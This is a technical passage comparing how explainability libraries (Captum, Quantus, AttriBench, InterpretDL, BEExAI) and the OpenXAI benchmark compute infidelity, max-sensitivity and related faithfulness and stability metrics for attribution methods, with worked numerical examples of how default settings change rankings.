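Several software libraries compute infidelity and max-sensitivity, so evaluators rarely need to write their own code. Captum computes both scores for models built in the neural-network framework PyTorch, and Quantus computes both for PyTorch and TensorFlow models. AttriBench also computes both. InterpretDL computes infidelity for images and text, and BEExAI computes it for tables of data. The libraries use Yeh and colleagues' names for the scores, but their default calculations all differ.

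| Score and source | Default perturbation | Draws | Baseline or radius | Treatment of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, Yeh and colleagues | Evaluator's choice | 1,000 | Depends on the perturbation | Optimal scaling in the experiments |
| Infidelity, Captum | None; user supplies it | 10 | No default baseline | Optimal scaling on request |
| Infidelity, Quantus | Square patches of size 4 | 10 | Black | No optimal scaling; division by the maximum on request |
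| Infidelity, AttriBench | None; user supplies it | User's choice | Depends on the perturbation | Always optimal scaling |
| Infidelity, InterpretDL | Squares of 32, 64 and 128 pixels | Every position on a grid | Mid-grey | Always optimal scaling |
| Infidelity, BEExAI | Replaces every feature | 5 | Zero plus noise (standard deviation 0.003) | No scaling |
| Max-sensitivity, Yeh and colleagues | Random points in the L∞ neighbourhood | 50 | 0.1 | Each explanation divided by its L2 norm; L2 distance |
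| Max-sensitivity, Captum | Uniform noise | 10 | 0.02 | L2 norm of the change, divided by that of the explanation at x |
| Max-sensitivity, Quantus | Uniform or Gaussian noise (documentation unclear) | 200 | 0.2 | L2 norm of the change, divided by a second L2 norm |
| Max-sensitivity, AttriBench | Uniform noise | User's choice | User's choice | Each explanation divided by its largest absolute score; L2 distance |

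Captum and Quantus use the Frobenius norm by default. For an explanation written as a single list of scores, this is the same as the L2 norm.

### Captum

Captum has no default perturbation for infidelity. The user writes a function that returns the perturbations I and the perturbed inputs x − I, and the library averages the squared gaps as in the 2019 definition. The example in *Metrics*, Captum's documentation page for both scores, is a poor one to copy because its noise is so small that it favours the gradient. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

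The user's function can also return only the perturbed inputs, in which case a helper computes I. By default, the helper's `multiply_by_inputs` flag is on, and the helper divides each change by the difference between the input and the baseline. This is correct for global scores, but the user has to turn the flag off for local scores such as the gradient.

Setting the flag incorrectly can reverse a ranking. In the earlier product example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) with three equally likely removals, the gradient has an infidelity of 12 and integrated gradients has 6. Leaving the flag on for both lowers the gradient's infidelity to 8.67, which makes it look better than it is. Turning the flag off for both and passing the global scores (3, 3) for integrated gradients raises that method's infidelity to 30, so the gradient appears better.

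The default of ten draws estimates the same infidelity as the 1,000 draws that Yeh and colleagues used, but with much more noise. Captum evaluates one explanation per call and draws new perturbations each time. In the product example, two calls with ten draws each would rank the gradient above integrated gradients about 12 percent of the time, although the gradient's true infidelity is twice as high. Averaging over many inputs reduces this risk, but a score for a single image needs far more than ten draws.

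Captum also passes all ten copies of an input to the user's function in one batch. If the function draws one random mask and applies it to the whole batch, all ten perturbations are identical and the score is based on a single draw.

The option `normalize=True` turns on optimal scaling, which is off by default. The default therefore follows the formula in the 2019 paper but not the experiments, in which Yeh and colleagues scaled every explanation. This can change the ranking of methods, because unscaled infidelity also depends on the overall size of a method's scores. With few draws, scaled infidelity is too low, because the library fits the scaling factor β to the same draws on which it measures the error. With ten draws, it is roughly a tenth too low on average. With one draw, or ten identical ones, it is zero for almost any explanation.

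For max-sensitivity, Captum adds uniform noise of up to 0.02 to every feature. The radius and the number of draws are both a fifth of those in the 2019 experiments, and both changes tend to lower the score. The smaller radius also changes the quantity being estimated, which becomes the maximum over a smaller neighbourhood.

Captum divides by the length of the explanation at x, which can also change the ranking. Yeh and colleagues rescale both explanations to unit length, so only a change of direction counts, whereas Captum also counts a change of length. If the Captum score s is below 1, no sampled explanation has turned by more than the angle whose sine is s. A score of 0.5 therefore means a turn of at most 30 degrees, or 0.52 on Yeh and colleagues' scale. A high score does not show that the direction changed, because the explanation may have changed only in length.

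### Quantus

Quantus puts infidelity in its faithfulness category and max-sensitivity in its robustness category. Its notebook *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* also lists localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. Completeness is in the axiomatic category, although infidelity with a fixed baseline equals the squared violation of completeness. A user who picks one metric from each category may therefore count closely related evidence twice.

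Quantus computes infidelity only for images, because its default perturbation replaces square patches with black. A 4 × 4 patch covers 2 percent of an MNIST digit but only 0.03 percent of a 224 × 224 photograph. Yeh and colleagues used squares of at least 10 × 10 on ImageNet, about six times the area. On photographs, the default therefore measures the effect of losing a tiny area rather than part of an object. Users can fix this by setting larger patch sizes.

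Quantus lists no option for optimal scaling. Its `normalise` option instead divides an explanation by its largest score by default. In the product example, this turns both the gradient and integrated gradients into (1, 0.67). The predicted drops are then 2, 2 and 4, while the actual drop is always 6, so both explanations have an infidelity of 12, compared with 4 under optimal scaling.

The gap widens if the model's outputs are larger. If the function is 10·x₁·x₂, dividing by the largest score still gives (1, 0.67), but the actual drop is 60. The infidelity is about 3,290, close to the 3,600 of an all-zero explanation. Dividing by the maximum removes the size information that infidelity is supposed to test, and doesn't fit a new scale to replace it.

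The scores also depend on the choice of model output. Quantus uses logits unless the user asks for probabilities. Captum uses whatever the model function returns, which is a probability in its documented example.

The Quantus documentation pages for infidelity and max-sensitivity contain the same generic example, which takes the absolute value of every attribution. This distorts infidelity, which depends on the signs. For the linear function 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient (3, −2) predicts the effect of every removal perfectly. Its absolute values, (3, 2), predict that removing x₂ will lower the output by 2, when it actually raises it by 2. If removing x₁, x₂ or both is equally likely, the infidelity rises from 0 to 10.67. Absolute values also hide sign reversals from max-sensitivity, so an explanation that changes from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) would have a max-sensitivity of zero.

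Quantus's max-sensitivity works for images, tables and time series. Its bound of 0.2 is twice the radius in the 2019 experiments, and it takes four times as many draws. Both settings tend to raise the score. The documentation is unclear about the default noise. The description says it is Gaussian, but the function's signature (its formal list of options and default values) leaves the entry empty. The same description appears for Quantus's average sensitivity, where the signature specifies uniform noise, so the mention of Gaussian noise may be out of date. Under uniform noise, no feature can change by more than 0.2, but Gaussian noise has no hard limit.

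The second unclear detail is whether the denominator is the norm of the explanation or of the input, which the documentation does not specify. If it is the norm of the explanation, methods with large scores have no disadvantage. If it is the norm of the input, every method is divided by the same number, so a method whose scores are ten times as large gets a max-sensitivity ten times as high. The ranking can therefore depend on which norm is used, and users should check this in the code of the version they run.

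The default settings of Captum and Quantus can give very different scores for the same explanation, such as the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.82). This gradient flips only if the two coordinates move a combined 0.18 towards each other. Captum's default radius of 0.02 allows only 0.04, so the score is exactly zero, indicating perfect stability, however many draws the user takes. With Quantus's default uniform noise of up to 0.2, about 15 percent of draws cause a flip, so its 200 draws are practically certain to include one. The score is then 1.41 if Quantus divides by the norm of the explanation and 1.09 if it divides by the norm of the input, both of which indicate a very unstable explanation.

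Quantus also has an option that returns no score if the model's prediction changes under the noise. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly required their attacks to leave the prediction unchanged. Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions.ipynb* warns that whether the prediction stays the same depends strongly on the type of noise and its settings. Inputs near a decision boundary are the most likely to go unscored, and more of them will as the noise grows. Two evaluators who use this option with different noise bounds may therefore average over different images.

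Results can also depend on the version of Quantus. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, a copy of the release notes, records several relevant changes:

- Version 0.1.6 fixed a bug in the creation of patches.
- Version 0.2.0 began to reject options it did not recognise. Before that, a misspelt option could go unnoticed.
- Version 0.3.0 changed the default way of normalising explanations, because the old one treated positive and negative scores differently.
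- Version 0.4.2 fixed an unspecified issue in the max-sensitivity code.

A paper that reports a Quantus score without a version number therefore leaves out part of the method.

### AttriBench, InterpretDL and BEExAI

AttriBench always applies optimal scaling to infidelity, as Yeh and colleagues did in their experiments. Its code allows the scaling factor β to be negative, so the score does not penalise an explanation with every sign reversed. The user supplies the perturbations and can request several versions of the output in one run, such as logits and probabilities, which makes it easy to check whether a ranking depends on the choice of perturbation or output.

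For max-sensitivity, AttriBench divides each explanation by its largest absolute score instead of its Euclidean length. This changes the scale and can change the ranking, because it penalises explanations that spread their scores over many features. Suppose one explanation gives a single pixel a score of 1 and all others 0, and perturbing the input moves that score to another pixel. The distance between the original and new explanations is √2, or about 1.41. If a second explanation gives 50 pixels a score of 1 and the perturbation moves those scores to 50 other pixels, the distance is √100, or 10. Both explanations have changed completely, and dividing by length would give each a distance of 1.41.

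InterpretDL computes infidelity for images without random draws. It covers part of the image with a grey square of 32, 64 or 128 pixels a side and moves the square in steps of 8 pixels. For a 224 × 224 image, this gives 625, 441 and 169 positions, or 1,235 perturbations in total. The squares are larger than those Yeh and colleagues used on ImageNet, so the score is based on the loss of larger parts of the image.

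The library then adds up the scores of the covered pixels, which treats every explanation as global. Global explanations are still measured correctly, but a local one, such as a gradient, is in the wrong units unless it is converted first. Optimal scaling only partly corrects this. In the product example, both methods should have a scaled infidelity of 4, but the unconverted gradient would get 4.42.

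InterpretDL stores the drops in the model's output so that the user can test several explanations of the same image without recomputing the drops. But the code does not check whether the image has changed. Unless the user sets `recompute=True` or creates a new evaluator, it compares the second image's explanation with the first image's drops and returns an infidelity score that looks normal but is meaningless.

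For text, InterpretDL replaces tokens (words or word fragments) with a padding token. By default, it removes runs of one to five neighbouring tokens. For long documents, it can instead remove a random 1 to 5 percent of the tokens, with 40 draws for each percentage. The default is closer to square removal because it removes neighbouring tokens together. The long-document option removes scattered tokens, so the surrounding words may still show what is missing.

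BEExAI departs furthest from its own description, which refers to adding noise to the input. The code draws noise ε with a standard deviation of 0.003, sets I to x − ε, and runs the model on x − I, which equals ε. The model therefore receives an input close to zero, not one close to x. This tests completeness with a slightly noisy baseline of zero. That can be a reasonable test, especially if the data have been standardised so that zero is the mean of each column, but it does not measure the response to small noise.

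For regression models, BEExAI also takes the absolute value of the change in output but keeps the sign of the predicted change. A wrong explanation can therefore score better than a correct one. For f(x) = −2x at x = 3, replacing the input with zero raises the output by 6, so f(3) − f(0) = −6. The correct gradient, −2, also gives −6, but the code compares this with +6, so the correct gradient gets an infidelity of about 144 while the opposite score, +2, gets about zero.

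Alongside the score for an explanation, BEExAI can report two baselines that the definition lacks, the scores for random attributions and for the explanations of a random model. An infidelity of 3 means little alone, but it is easier to interpret if we know that random attributions score 3.1.

### The same explanation in two libraries

The product example shows how much the score can depend on the code. Suppose one evaluator uses Captum with the Gaussian noise from its documentation and another uses BEExAI with its defaults, both with a standard deviation of 0.003. Both test the local scores for the gradient, (3, 2), and for integrated gradients, (1.5, 1), at the input (2, 3).

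In Captum, a perturbation (I₁, I₂) lowers the output by 3I₁ + 2I₂ − I₁I₂. The gradient misses only the last term, so its infidelity is 0.003⁴, or about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. Integrated gradients predicts only half of 3I₁ + 2I₂, so its infidelity is much worse, at about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

In BEExAI, the perturbation is about (2, 3), which removes both features, and the output falls by about 6. The gradient predicts a drop of 3·2 + 2·3 = 12, so its infidelity is about 36. Integrated gradients predicts 1.5·2 + 1·3 = 6, so its infidelity is close to zero. This reverses the ranking, although both evaluators would report "infidelity with Gaussian noise of 0.003" and both used the library correctly.

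Max-sensitivity can disagree in the same way. Suppose a classifier gives one class the probability p = σ(30x₁ + 20x₂ − 23), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. The gradient is p(1 − p)·(30, 20), so it always points in the same direction and changes only in length.

At (0.5, 0.5), the logit is 2 and p(1 − p) is 0.105. Lowering both features by 0.02 reduces the logit to 1 and raises p(1 − p) to 0.197, so the gradient becomes 87 percent longer. This is the largest change within a radius of 0.02, so Captum's formula gives 0.87. AttriBench's formula gives zero, because dividing each explanation by its largest attribution score makes the two identical. If the evaluator explains the logit instead of the probability, the gradient is constant and both libraries give zero.

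Captum and AttriBench can also rank explanations differently. An explanation that changed from (3, 2) to (2, 3) would score 0.39 in Captum and 0.47 in AttriBench, making it more stable than the classifier's gradient by Captum's score and less stable by AttriBench's. AttriBench's score is more useful to someone who reads only the heatmap's pattern, since a change of length doesn't affect that pattern. Someone who uses the gradient to estimate how far the probability will move needs to know that the gradient's length nearly doubles, which Captum's score reflects.

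### Settings in recent papers

Few users keep the defaults, and even the libraries' own examples change them. Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started.ipynb* computes max-sensitivity with 10 draws instead of 200 and a bound of 0.1 instead of 0.2. It also uses uniform noise, takes absolute values and normalises the explanations. Using fewer draws and a smaller bound tends to lower the score, while taking absolute values and normalising change which differences between explanations count. Scores computed with the tutorial's settings are therefore not comparable to scores computed with the defaults, although both can be reported as "max-sensitivity, computed with Quantus".

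*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* also adjusts Quantus, using patches for infidelity and lowering the max-sensitivity bound from 0.2 to 0.02, the same radius as Captum's default. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, the lower bound alone would take the score from above 1 to zero. It is a sensible choice for studying barely visible noise, since 0.2 allows changes of about 50 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

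*FRInGe* computes infidelity with the same Gaussian noise as Captum's example, except that the standard deviation is 0.02 instead of 0.003. In the product example, this change multiplies the gradient's infidelity by about 2,000 and that of integrated gradients by about 44. The ranking stays the same, but no single factor converts one set of scores into the other.

*DocXEval* (2026) adds noise to each modality, or type of input, such as text or images. Noise of a given size may be negligible for pixels but large for the numbers that represent words, and a combined score would then mostly reflect one modality.

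Max-sensitivity scores from different papers may not be comparable even when some of their settings match. *FRInGe* uses the same radius and number of draws as Captum's defaults but divides by the size of the perturbation. *NoiseGrad* uses the same bound as Quantus but far fewer draws.

In practice, this limits comparisons to scores from one paper that use the same model, inputs and settings. Readers could compare max-sensitivity scores from two papers if both used Captum's defaults, the same trained network, the same input scaling and the same choice of output. Comparing infidelity scores would also require the same perturbation function, which Captum leaves to each user. InterpretDL's infidelity for images is the easiest of these scores to compare across papers, because the library fixes the squares, the grey value and the scaling, and uses no random sampling.

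## How OpenXAI replaced both metrics

OpenXAI is an open-source framework for comparing attribution methods on tables of data, such as credit applications and medical records. It combines datasets, trained models, explanation methods and metrics, and its public leaderboards accept new methods. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) lists twenty-two metrics. Eight measure faithfulness and three measure stability. The other eleven measure fairness by comparing the average of each faithfulness or stability score between two groups, such as men and women.

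Neither infidelity nor max-sensitivity is on the list, and the paper does not cite the 2019 article by Yeh and colleagues, so it does not argue against either metric. Its closest criticism is to call the stability measures in Quantus "somewhat outdated", although Quantus has its own versions of the stability metrics that OpenXAI uses.

### Letting the explanation change with the model

OpenXAI's stability metrics come from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, a paper by seven of OpenXAI's eight authors. They object that the Lipschitz ratio of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola assumes a model behaves the same way at any two nearby inputs. They argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes, because it should describe the model. The same objection applies to max-sensitivity.

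They illustrate this with a small network that separates two classes of points in the plane. The network assigned every perturbed point to the same class as the original, but for some of these points, the values in its hidden layer were far from the original's and close to those of the other class. A good explanation might well reflect this difference in how the network reached the same answer.

Their three metrics therefore divide the change in the explanation by a change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. Let D be the relative change in the explanation between x and a nearby input x′:

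D = ‖(Φ(f, x) − Φ(f, x′)) / Φ(f, x)‖

The division inside the norm is feature by feature, so a score that goes from 0.5 to 0.4 counts as a change of 20 percent. The metrics are then:

- Relative input stability (RIS) = max D / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε)
- Relative representation stability (RRS) = max D / max(‖(L(x) − L(x′))/L(x)‖, ε)
- Relative output stability (ROS) = max D / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε)

L(x) is the list of values in a hidden layer, and h(x) is the logit. The first "max" in each formula takes the largest value of the whole ratio over neighbours x′ with the same predicted class as x. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Despite the names, a higher score means a less stable explanation.

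Suppose the input moves from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1) and the explanation moves from (1.0, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.4). Without rescaling, the max-sensitivity value for this pair would be the distance between the explanations, √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. Both scores change by 20 percent, so D is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. The first feature changes by 5 percent and the second stays the same, so the relative change in the input is 0.05.

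| Measure | Change in the model or input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between explanations | Not used | 0.22 |
| Lipschitz ratio | Input moves by 0.1 | 2.2 |
| RIS | Input moves by 5 percent | 5.7 |
| RRS | Hidden layer moves from (1, 4) to (1.2, 4) | 1.4 |
| ROS | Logit moves by 0.5 | 0.57 |
| ROS | Logit moves by 0.01 | 28 |

The explanation changes by the same amount in the last two rows, so max-sensitivity cannot distinguish them. But under ROS, the change counts as reasonable where the output moves by 0.5 and as a serious instability where the output hardly moves.

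### When the ratios mislead

A feature with an attribution score close to zero can dominate D. If the explanation moves from (1.0, 0.001) to (1.0, 0.011), the change is hard to see on a chart, but the second score has grown by 1,000 percent, so D is 10. RIS then rises from 5.7 to 200 for the same movement of the input. If a score is exactly zero, D is undefined, because ε applies only to the denominator of RIS. Input features equal to zero, which are common in tables with yes-or-no columns, make that denominator undefined too.

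The current version of the *OpenXAI* paper reduces this problem by dividing by the length of the whole vector instead of dividing feature by feature. The explanation in the last example then changes by only 1 percent, and RIS is about 0.22. In the original example, RIS falls only slightly, from 5.7 to 4.5. An explanation whose scores are all close to zero still inflates the ratio.

ROS has a deeper problem when the output barely changes, because the score then depends on the choice of ε. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ and the explanation is its gradient, which is (3, 2) at the input (2, 3). If the input moves to (2.1, 3.1), the output rises by 0.51 and the gradient becomes (3.1, 2.1), which gives a ratio of 0.12. If it moves instead to about (2.06, 2.913), the output stays at 6 but the gradient becomes (2.913, 2.06). D is then about 0.042 and the denominator is ε, so the score is 42 if ε is 0.001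 and 4,200 if ε is 0.00001.

The gradient is the correct slope at each of these points, so the high score does not indicate a fault in the explanation. Such examples are common, because a point in a smooth model with two or more features nearly always has close neighbours with the same output, and the worst case tends to be one of them. Random draws rarely land exactly on such a neighbour, but more draws get closer to one, so the estimated ROS can keep rising until it reaches the limit set by ε. Comparing ROS between methods therefore requires the same ε and the same draws. The equal-output neighbourhood of Bhatt and colleagues has a similar weakness.

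ROS also depends on the scale of the output, so doubling every logit halves it without changing the predicted classes. *OpenXAI* avoids this by using predicted probabilities, but these barely change when the model is confident. When a logit rises from 5 to 5.5, the probability rises only from 0.9933 to 0.9959. In the worked example, dividing by the change in probability instead of the change in the logit would raise the score from 0.57 to more than 100.

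RRS can detect a change in the network's internal computation that leaves the output unchanged, but only if it uses a suitable layer. Agarwal and colleagues use the first hidden layer of their neural network, before its ReLU units are applied. The values at that point are a linear function of the input, so their version of RRS measures how far the input has moved in a different set of coordinates. It does not directly record which units switch on or off, although detecting those changes was the reason for looking inside the network.

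None of the three metrics fully implements the argument behind them. They allow an explanation to change where the model changes, but they don't penalize an explanation that stays the same there. A constant explanation therefore gets a perfect score on all three, as it does on max-sensitivity.

Agarwal and colleagues also relate the metrics to each other. If L₁ limits how fast the hidden layer can change with the input, they state that

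RIS < L₁ · (‖h₁(x)‖ / ‖x‖) · RRS

where h₁(x) is the hidden layer. A similar bound limits RRS by ROS. An explanation that is stable relative to the output would then also be stable relative to the representation and the input, up to factors that depend on the network.

The proof treats feature-by-feature division as division by the length of the whole vector, and the bound can fail when the division is actually done feature by feature. Suppose the input is the single number 1 and the hidden layer is (x − 0.999, 1), so L₁ is 1. When x rises to 1.1, the first unit rises from 0.001 to 0.101, a relative change of 100. If the explanation changes by 10 percent, RIS is 1 and RRS is 0.001, but the bound would limit RIS to about 0.001. The proof works for the whole-vector version in the current OpenXAI paper, except where ε takes effect.

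### The experiments and a reversal

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random baseline on three datasets: German Credit (1,000 bank clients), COMPAS (18,876 defendants) and Adult (48,842 people, classified by income). For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They perturbed each of 100 test points 50 times, adding Gaussian noise with a spread of 0.05 to continuous features and apparently flipping binary features with a probability of 0.03.

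No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average across the datasets and the representation and output metrics, ahead of the others by 12.7 percent. Its noise had the same spread as the perturbations, 0.05, so it was averaging over roughly the region in which the team tested it. Every method had a lower median RIS than median RRS or ROS, but the three ratios have different denominators, so comparing them reveals little about the explanations. No measured score exceeded the bound on RIS. The bound was on average 233 percent higher than the measured value, or more than three times as large, although the paper calls it tight.

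The OpenXAI benchmark at first gave similar results. In an early version, which reported scores on a logarithmic scale, SmoothGrad had a RIS of −4.78 for logistic regression on German Credit, compared with −2.00 for integrated gradients and 6.27 for random attributions. In the current version, integrated gradients is usually the most stable method, and SmoothGrad often scores close to random. For logistic regression on Framingham Heart Study data, integrated gradients has a RIS of 0.43, SmoothGrad 8.59 and random attributions 11.76.

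Several settings changed between the versions, including the formulas, but the reversal most likely came from shrinking the perturbations, whose spread fell from 0.05 to 0.00001. SmoothGrad averages 500 noisy gradients, so sampling alone can make two explanations differ slightly. A 1 percent difference adds only about 0.1 to the ratio if the input has moved by 10 percent, but it adds 500 if the input has moved by 0.002 percent. LIME and SHAP also rely on sampling and also score far worse than the gradient. The current benchmark fixes the random seed of every explanation method, but the scores suggest that the noise still differed between neighbouring inputs.

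If so, the current ranking mainly separates methods that sample from methods that do not. That difference may matter to someone who needs reproducible explanations, but the 2022 experiments measured a different property.

Explanations close to zero can inflate RRS, as the neural network trained on the Framingham data shows. Its RRS on the logarithmic scale is 11.25 for random attributions but 25.94 for SmoothGrad and 26.52 for LIME. If the logarithms are natural, SmoothGrad is by this measure more than two million times less stable than random attributions. The benchmark ties its random seed to the test point, so every method should have the same perturbed inputs and the same denominators. The difference must then come from D, which can be that large only if some of the original explanations were almost zero. A median would be safer than an average over 1,000 test points, which can reflect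 just a few of them.

### Prediction gaps in place of infidelity

Two of OpenXAI's eight faithfulness metrics test the explanation against the model's output, as infidelity does. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds noise to the k features with the highest scores and measures the average change in the predicted probability:

PGI = E[|f(x) − f(x′)|]

The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the same for the remaining features. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. By default, the current version of OpenXAI draws 100 perturbations with a spread of 0.1, on features scaled to between 0 and 1. It flips binary features with a probability of 0.1·√(2/π), or about 0.08, so that they change by the same amount on average as continuous ones.

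The explanation is used only to select the k features, so the sizes of its scores do not matter. In the product example at (2, 3), the gradient, (3, 2), and integrated gradients, (1.5, 1), both rank x₁ first. If we treat the output as the prediction and use k = 1 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, both have a PGI of 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 and a PGU of 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. An absurd explanation with scores of (300, 2) gets the same results.

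| Explanation | PGI | PGU | Infidelity under removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, (3, 2) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, (1.5, 1) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 6 |
| Scores of (300, 2) | 0.24 | 0.16 | About 238,000 |

Infidelity distinguishes all three because it depends on the size of the predicted change. With more features, the prediction gaps miss even more. If k is 5, swapping the features ranked first and fifth changes neither gap. Reversing every sign also changes neither gap if the code selects features by absolute score.

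Ties are common in the benchmark. For logistic regression on the Pima Indians Diabetes data, the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all have a PGI of 0.021 and a PGU of 0.026. Random attributions have a PGI of 0.013 and a PGU of 0.031. Both metrics show that the four methods are better than chance, but neither can rank them.

An early version of the *OpenXAI* paper reported that SmoothGrad was the most faithful method, ahead by 30.7 percent on PGU. For logistic regression on the Adult data, SmoothGrad had a PGI of 0.485 and the plain gradient 0.297. But both had a perfect rank correlation with the same reference explanation, so they ranked the features identically and should have had nearly equal PGIs. Something else must have caused the difference, perhaps using signed scores in one calculation and absolute scores in the other.

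Because the prediction gap ignores the size of attributions, the evaluator does not have to convert units or choose a scaling factor, and can compare methods such as Guided Backpropagation fairly with others. The result is also easy to explain to a loan officer, since it measures how much the prediction moves when the listed features change. For someone who will read only the top few features, the prediction gap may be a more relevant test than infidelity.

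Prediction gaps still depend on the perturbation, and small noise favours local explanations. In the investment formula, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, the local scores rank x₂ first, while the global scores rank x₁ first. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one dollar to x₂ moves the forecast by about 8 dollars on average, compared with 0.84 dollars for x₁. The local explanation therefore has nearly ten times the PGI of the global one, although both are correct.

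This probably explains why SHAP and gradient × input, which multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value, do so badly in the benchmark. Both produce global scores, and both have a PGI of 0.015 on the Pima data, barely above random. OpenXAI runs integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the input, so it is tested as a local explanation.

### Agreement with a known answer

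The other six faithfulness metrics compare an explanation with a reference explanation. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two have in common. Rank agreement also requires each feature to have the same position, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare only the order of the features, not the size of their scores.

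These metrics require a correct explanation to compare against, and knowing how the data were generated is not enough to determine it. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of labels that depend only on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model might rely on C and D and still be accurate, and an explanation that correctly reported this would fail a test based on A and B.

OpenXAI's solution is a generator called SynthGauss, which produces well-separated clusters of points with independent features. Each cluster has its own relevant features and weights. OpenXAI proves that the most accurate model for such data must use the features in the intended way, but the theorem does not cover less accurate models. On the synthetic data, OpenXAI's neural network reaches 90.32 percent accuracy and its logistic regression 81.76 percent, so neither necessarily uses the intended features.

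For logistic regression, the reference is evidently the model's own coefficients, because the gradient scores perfectly on all six metrics even on the synthetic data, where each cluster has its own list of features and a single set of coefficients could not match them all. Using the coefficients avoids the gap between data and model, but it makes the test easy for local methods. The gradient of a logistic regression is always proportional to its coefficients, so the perfect score follows from algebra. SHAP and gradient × input measure something different and score poorly. On the Pima data, both have a feature agreement of 0.195, compared with 0.154 for random attributions.

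The reference and the explanation must also be for the same output. In the early version, the gradient's feature agreement on the Adult data was 0.923, but its sign agreement was only 0.138. A likely reason is that the code explained the predicted class while the coefficients described the high-income class, which reverses every sign for people predicted to have low incomes. Infidelity avoids this problem if the evaluator uses the same output for the explanation and the model runs.

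Comparing an explanation with a known answer is still the strongest test, because the result does not depend on how the model responds to artificial perturbations. The main limitation is that known answers exist only for simple models or artificial data, and a method that explains a logistic regression perfectly may fail on a deep network.

### Comparing inputs with similar outputs

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, also argue that stability metrics should consider the model's output. They worry that existing metrics count the network's weaknesses as faults in the explanation. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to one image, the network misclassified about half the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 percent. An explanation that changed under such noise might only be reflecting changes in the network's predictions.

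Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the explanation at x and the explanations at similar inputs. An input counts as similar if it lies within a distance ρ of x and its logit for the predicted class differs from that of x by at most δ. Bhatt and colleagues require equal outputs, whereas OSR allows this small difference. Unlike ROS, OSR does not divide by the output change, so a change close to zero cannot make it arbitrarily large.

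To find similar inputs, the team trains a generative adversarial network for each image. One part of the network generates images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from copies of the original. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a 224 × 224 chest X-ray. An extra term in the training objective is supposed to keep the logits close, but as printed it pushes them apart, because it penalises images whose logit has fallen by less than δ and not those whose logit has fallen by more. The paper reports that the generated images stayed within the limit anyway, presumably because the other terms kept them near the original.

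The tolerance is also large, with δ = 5 in the published examples. If the predicted class's logit falls by 5 and the others stay the same, the odds of that class fall by a factor of about 148. The team chose a high value to cover as many similar images as possible, but it weakens the claim that the network treats these images alike.

Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained networks with versions trained for only one or two epochs (passes through the data). On CIFAR-10, the well-trained network was 83.9 percent accurate and the briefly trained one 56.9 percent. A version of the sensitivity measure from Bhatt and colleagues ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the briefly trained one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on all three datasets. The team takes this as evidence that OSR measures the explanation method and not the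 network.

That conclusion does not quite follow, because an attribution explanation depends on the model, and a method could well be more stable on one network than another. The constant order might also partly reflect the size of each method's scores, since OSR does not rescale them. SmoothGrad came second on OSR but last on faithfulness correlation.

### Measuring the noise in the explanation itself

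Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, address the sampling noise that probably distorts OpenXAI's current scores. They run a randomised explanation method many times on the same input, without perturbing it, and assess whether another run would rank the features in the same order.

Repeated runs give each feature a distribution of scores. The distance between two features' distributions p and q is one minus their overlap:

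d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance between two score distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair of distributions is at least a threshold distance apart. The team sets this threshold at 0.9. Two bell curves of equal width reach it when their averages differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. Scores averaging 0.30 and 0.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, just miss the threshold, with a distance of 0.88. Taking four times as many samples would typically halve the standard deviation and raise the distance to 0.99.

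The team tested LIME, SHAP, a counterfactual method called DiCE and random scores on four tabular datasets, running each method 50 times on each of 50 test points. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's k-stability was at least as high as LIME's on every point in two datasets, and on 74 and 96 percent of points in the other two. In the first two datasets, SHAP drew so many samples that its scores were practically identical in every run, so its advantage there came as much from the sampling budget as from the method.

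Attribution separability is a narrower metric than max-sensitivity. A deterministic method such as the plain gradient gets a perfect score whenever no two features tie, even if the gradient changes sharply at a nearby input. A low score need not indicate a fault, because two features may be almost equally important. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a completely unfaithful method can also get a perfect score by returning the same arbitrary but distinct scores every time. The metric is most useful as a check before measuring max-sensitivity or relative stability, because if a method's top features change places between runs on the same input, those scores will partly measure its randomness.

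## Whether the scores rank explanations reliably

People use infidelity and max-sensitivity mainly to rank explanation methods, so it matters whether a better score means a better explanation. Researchers have no known correct explanations to check against, so they have tested this by asking people to read the explanations, scrambling the network, comparing the rankings from different metrics, and deliberately damaging explanations.

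### The 2019 human study

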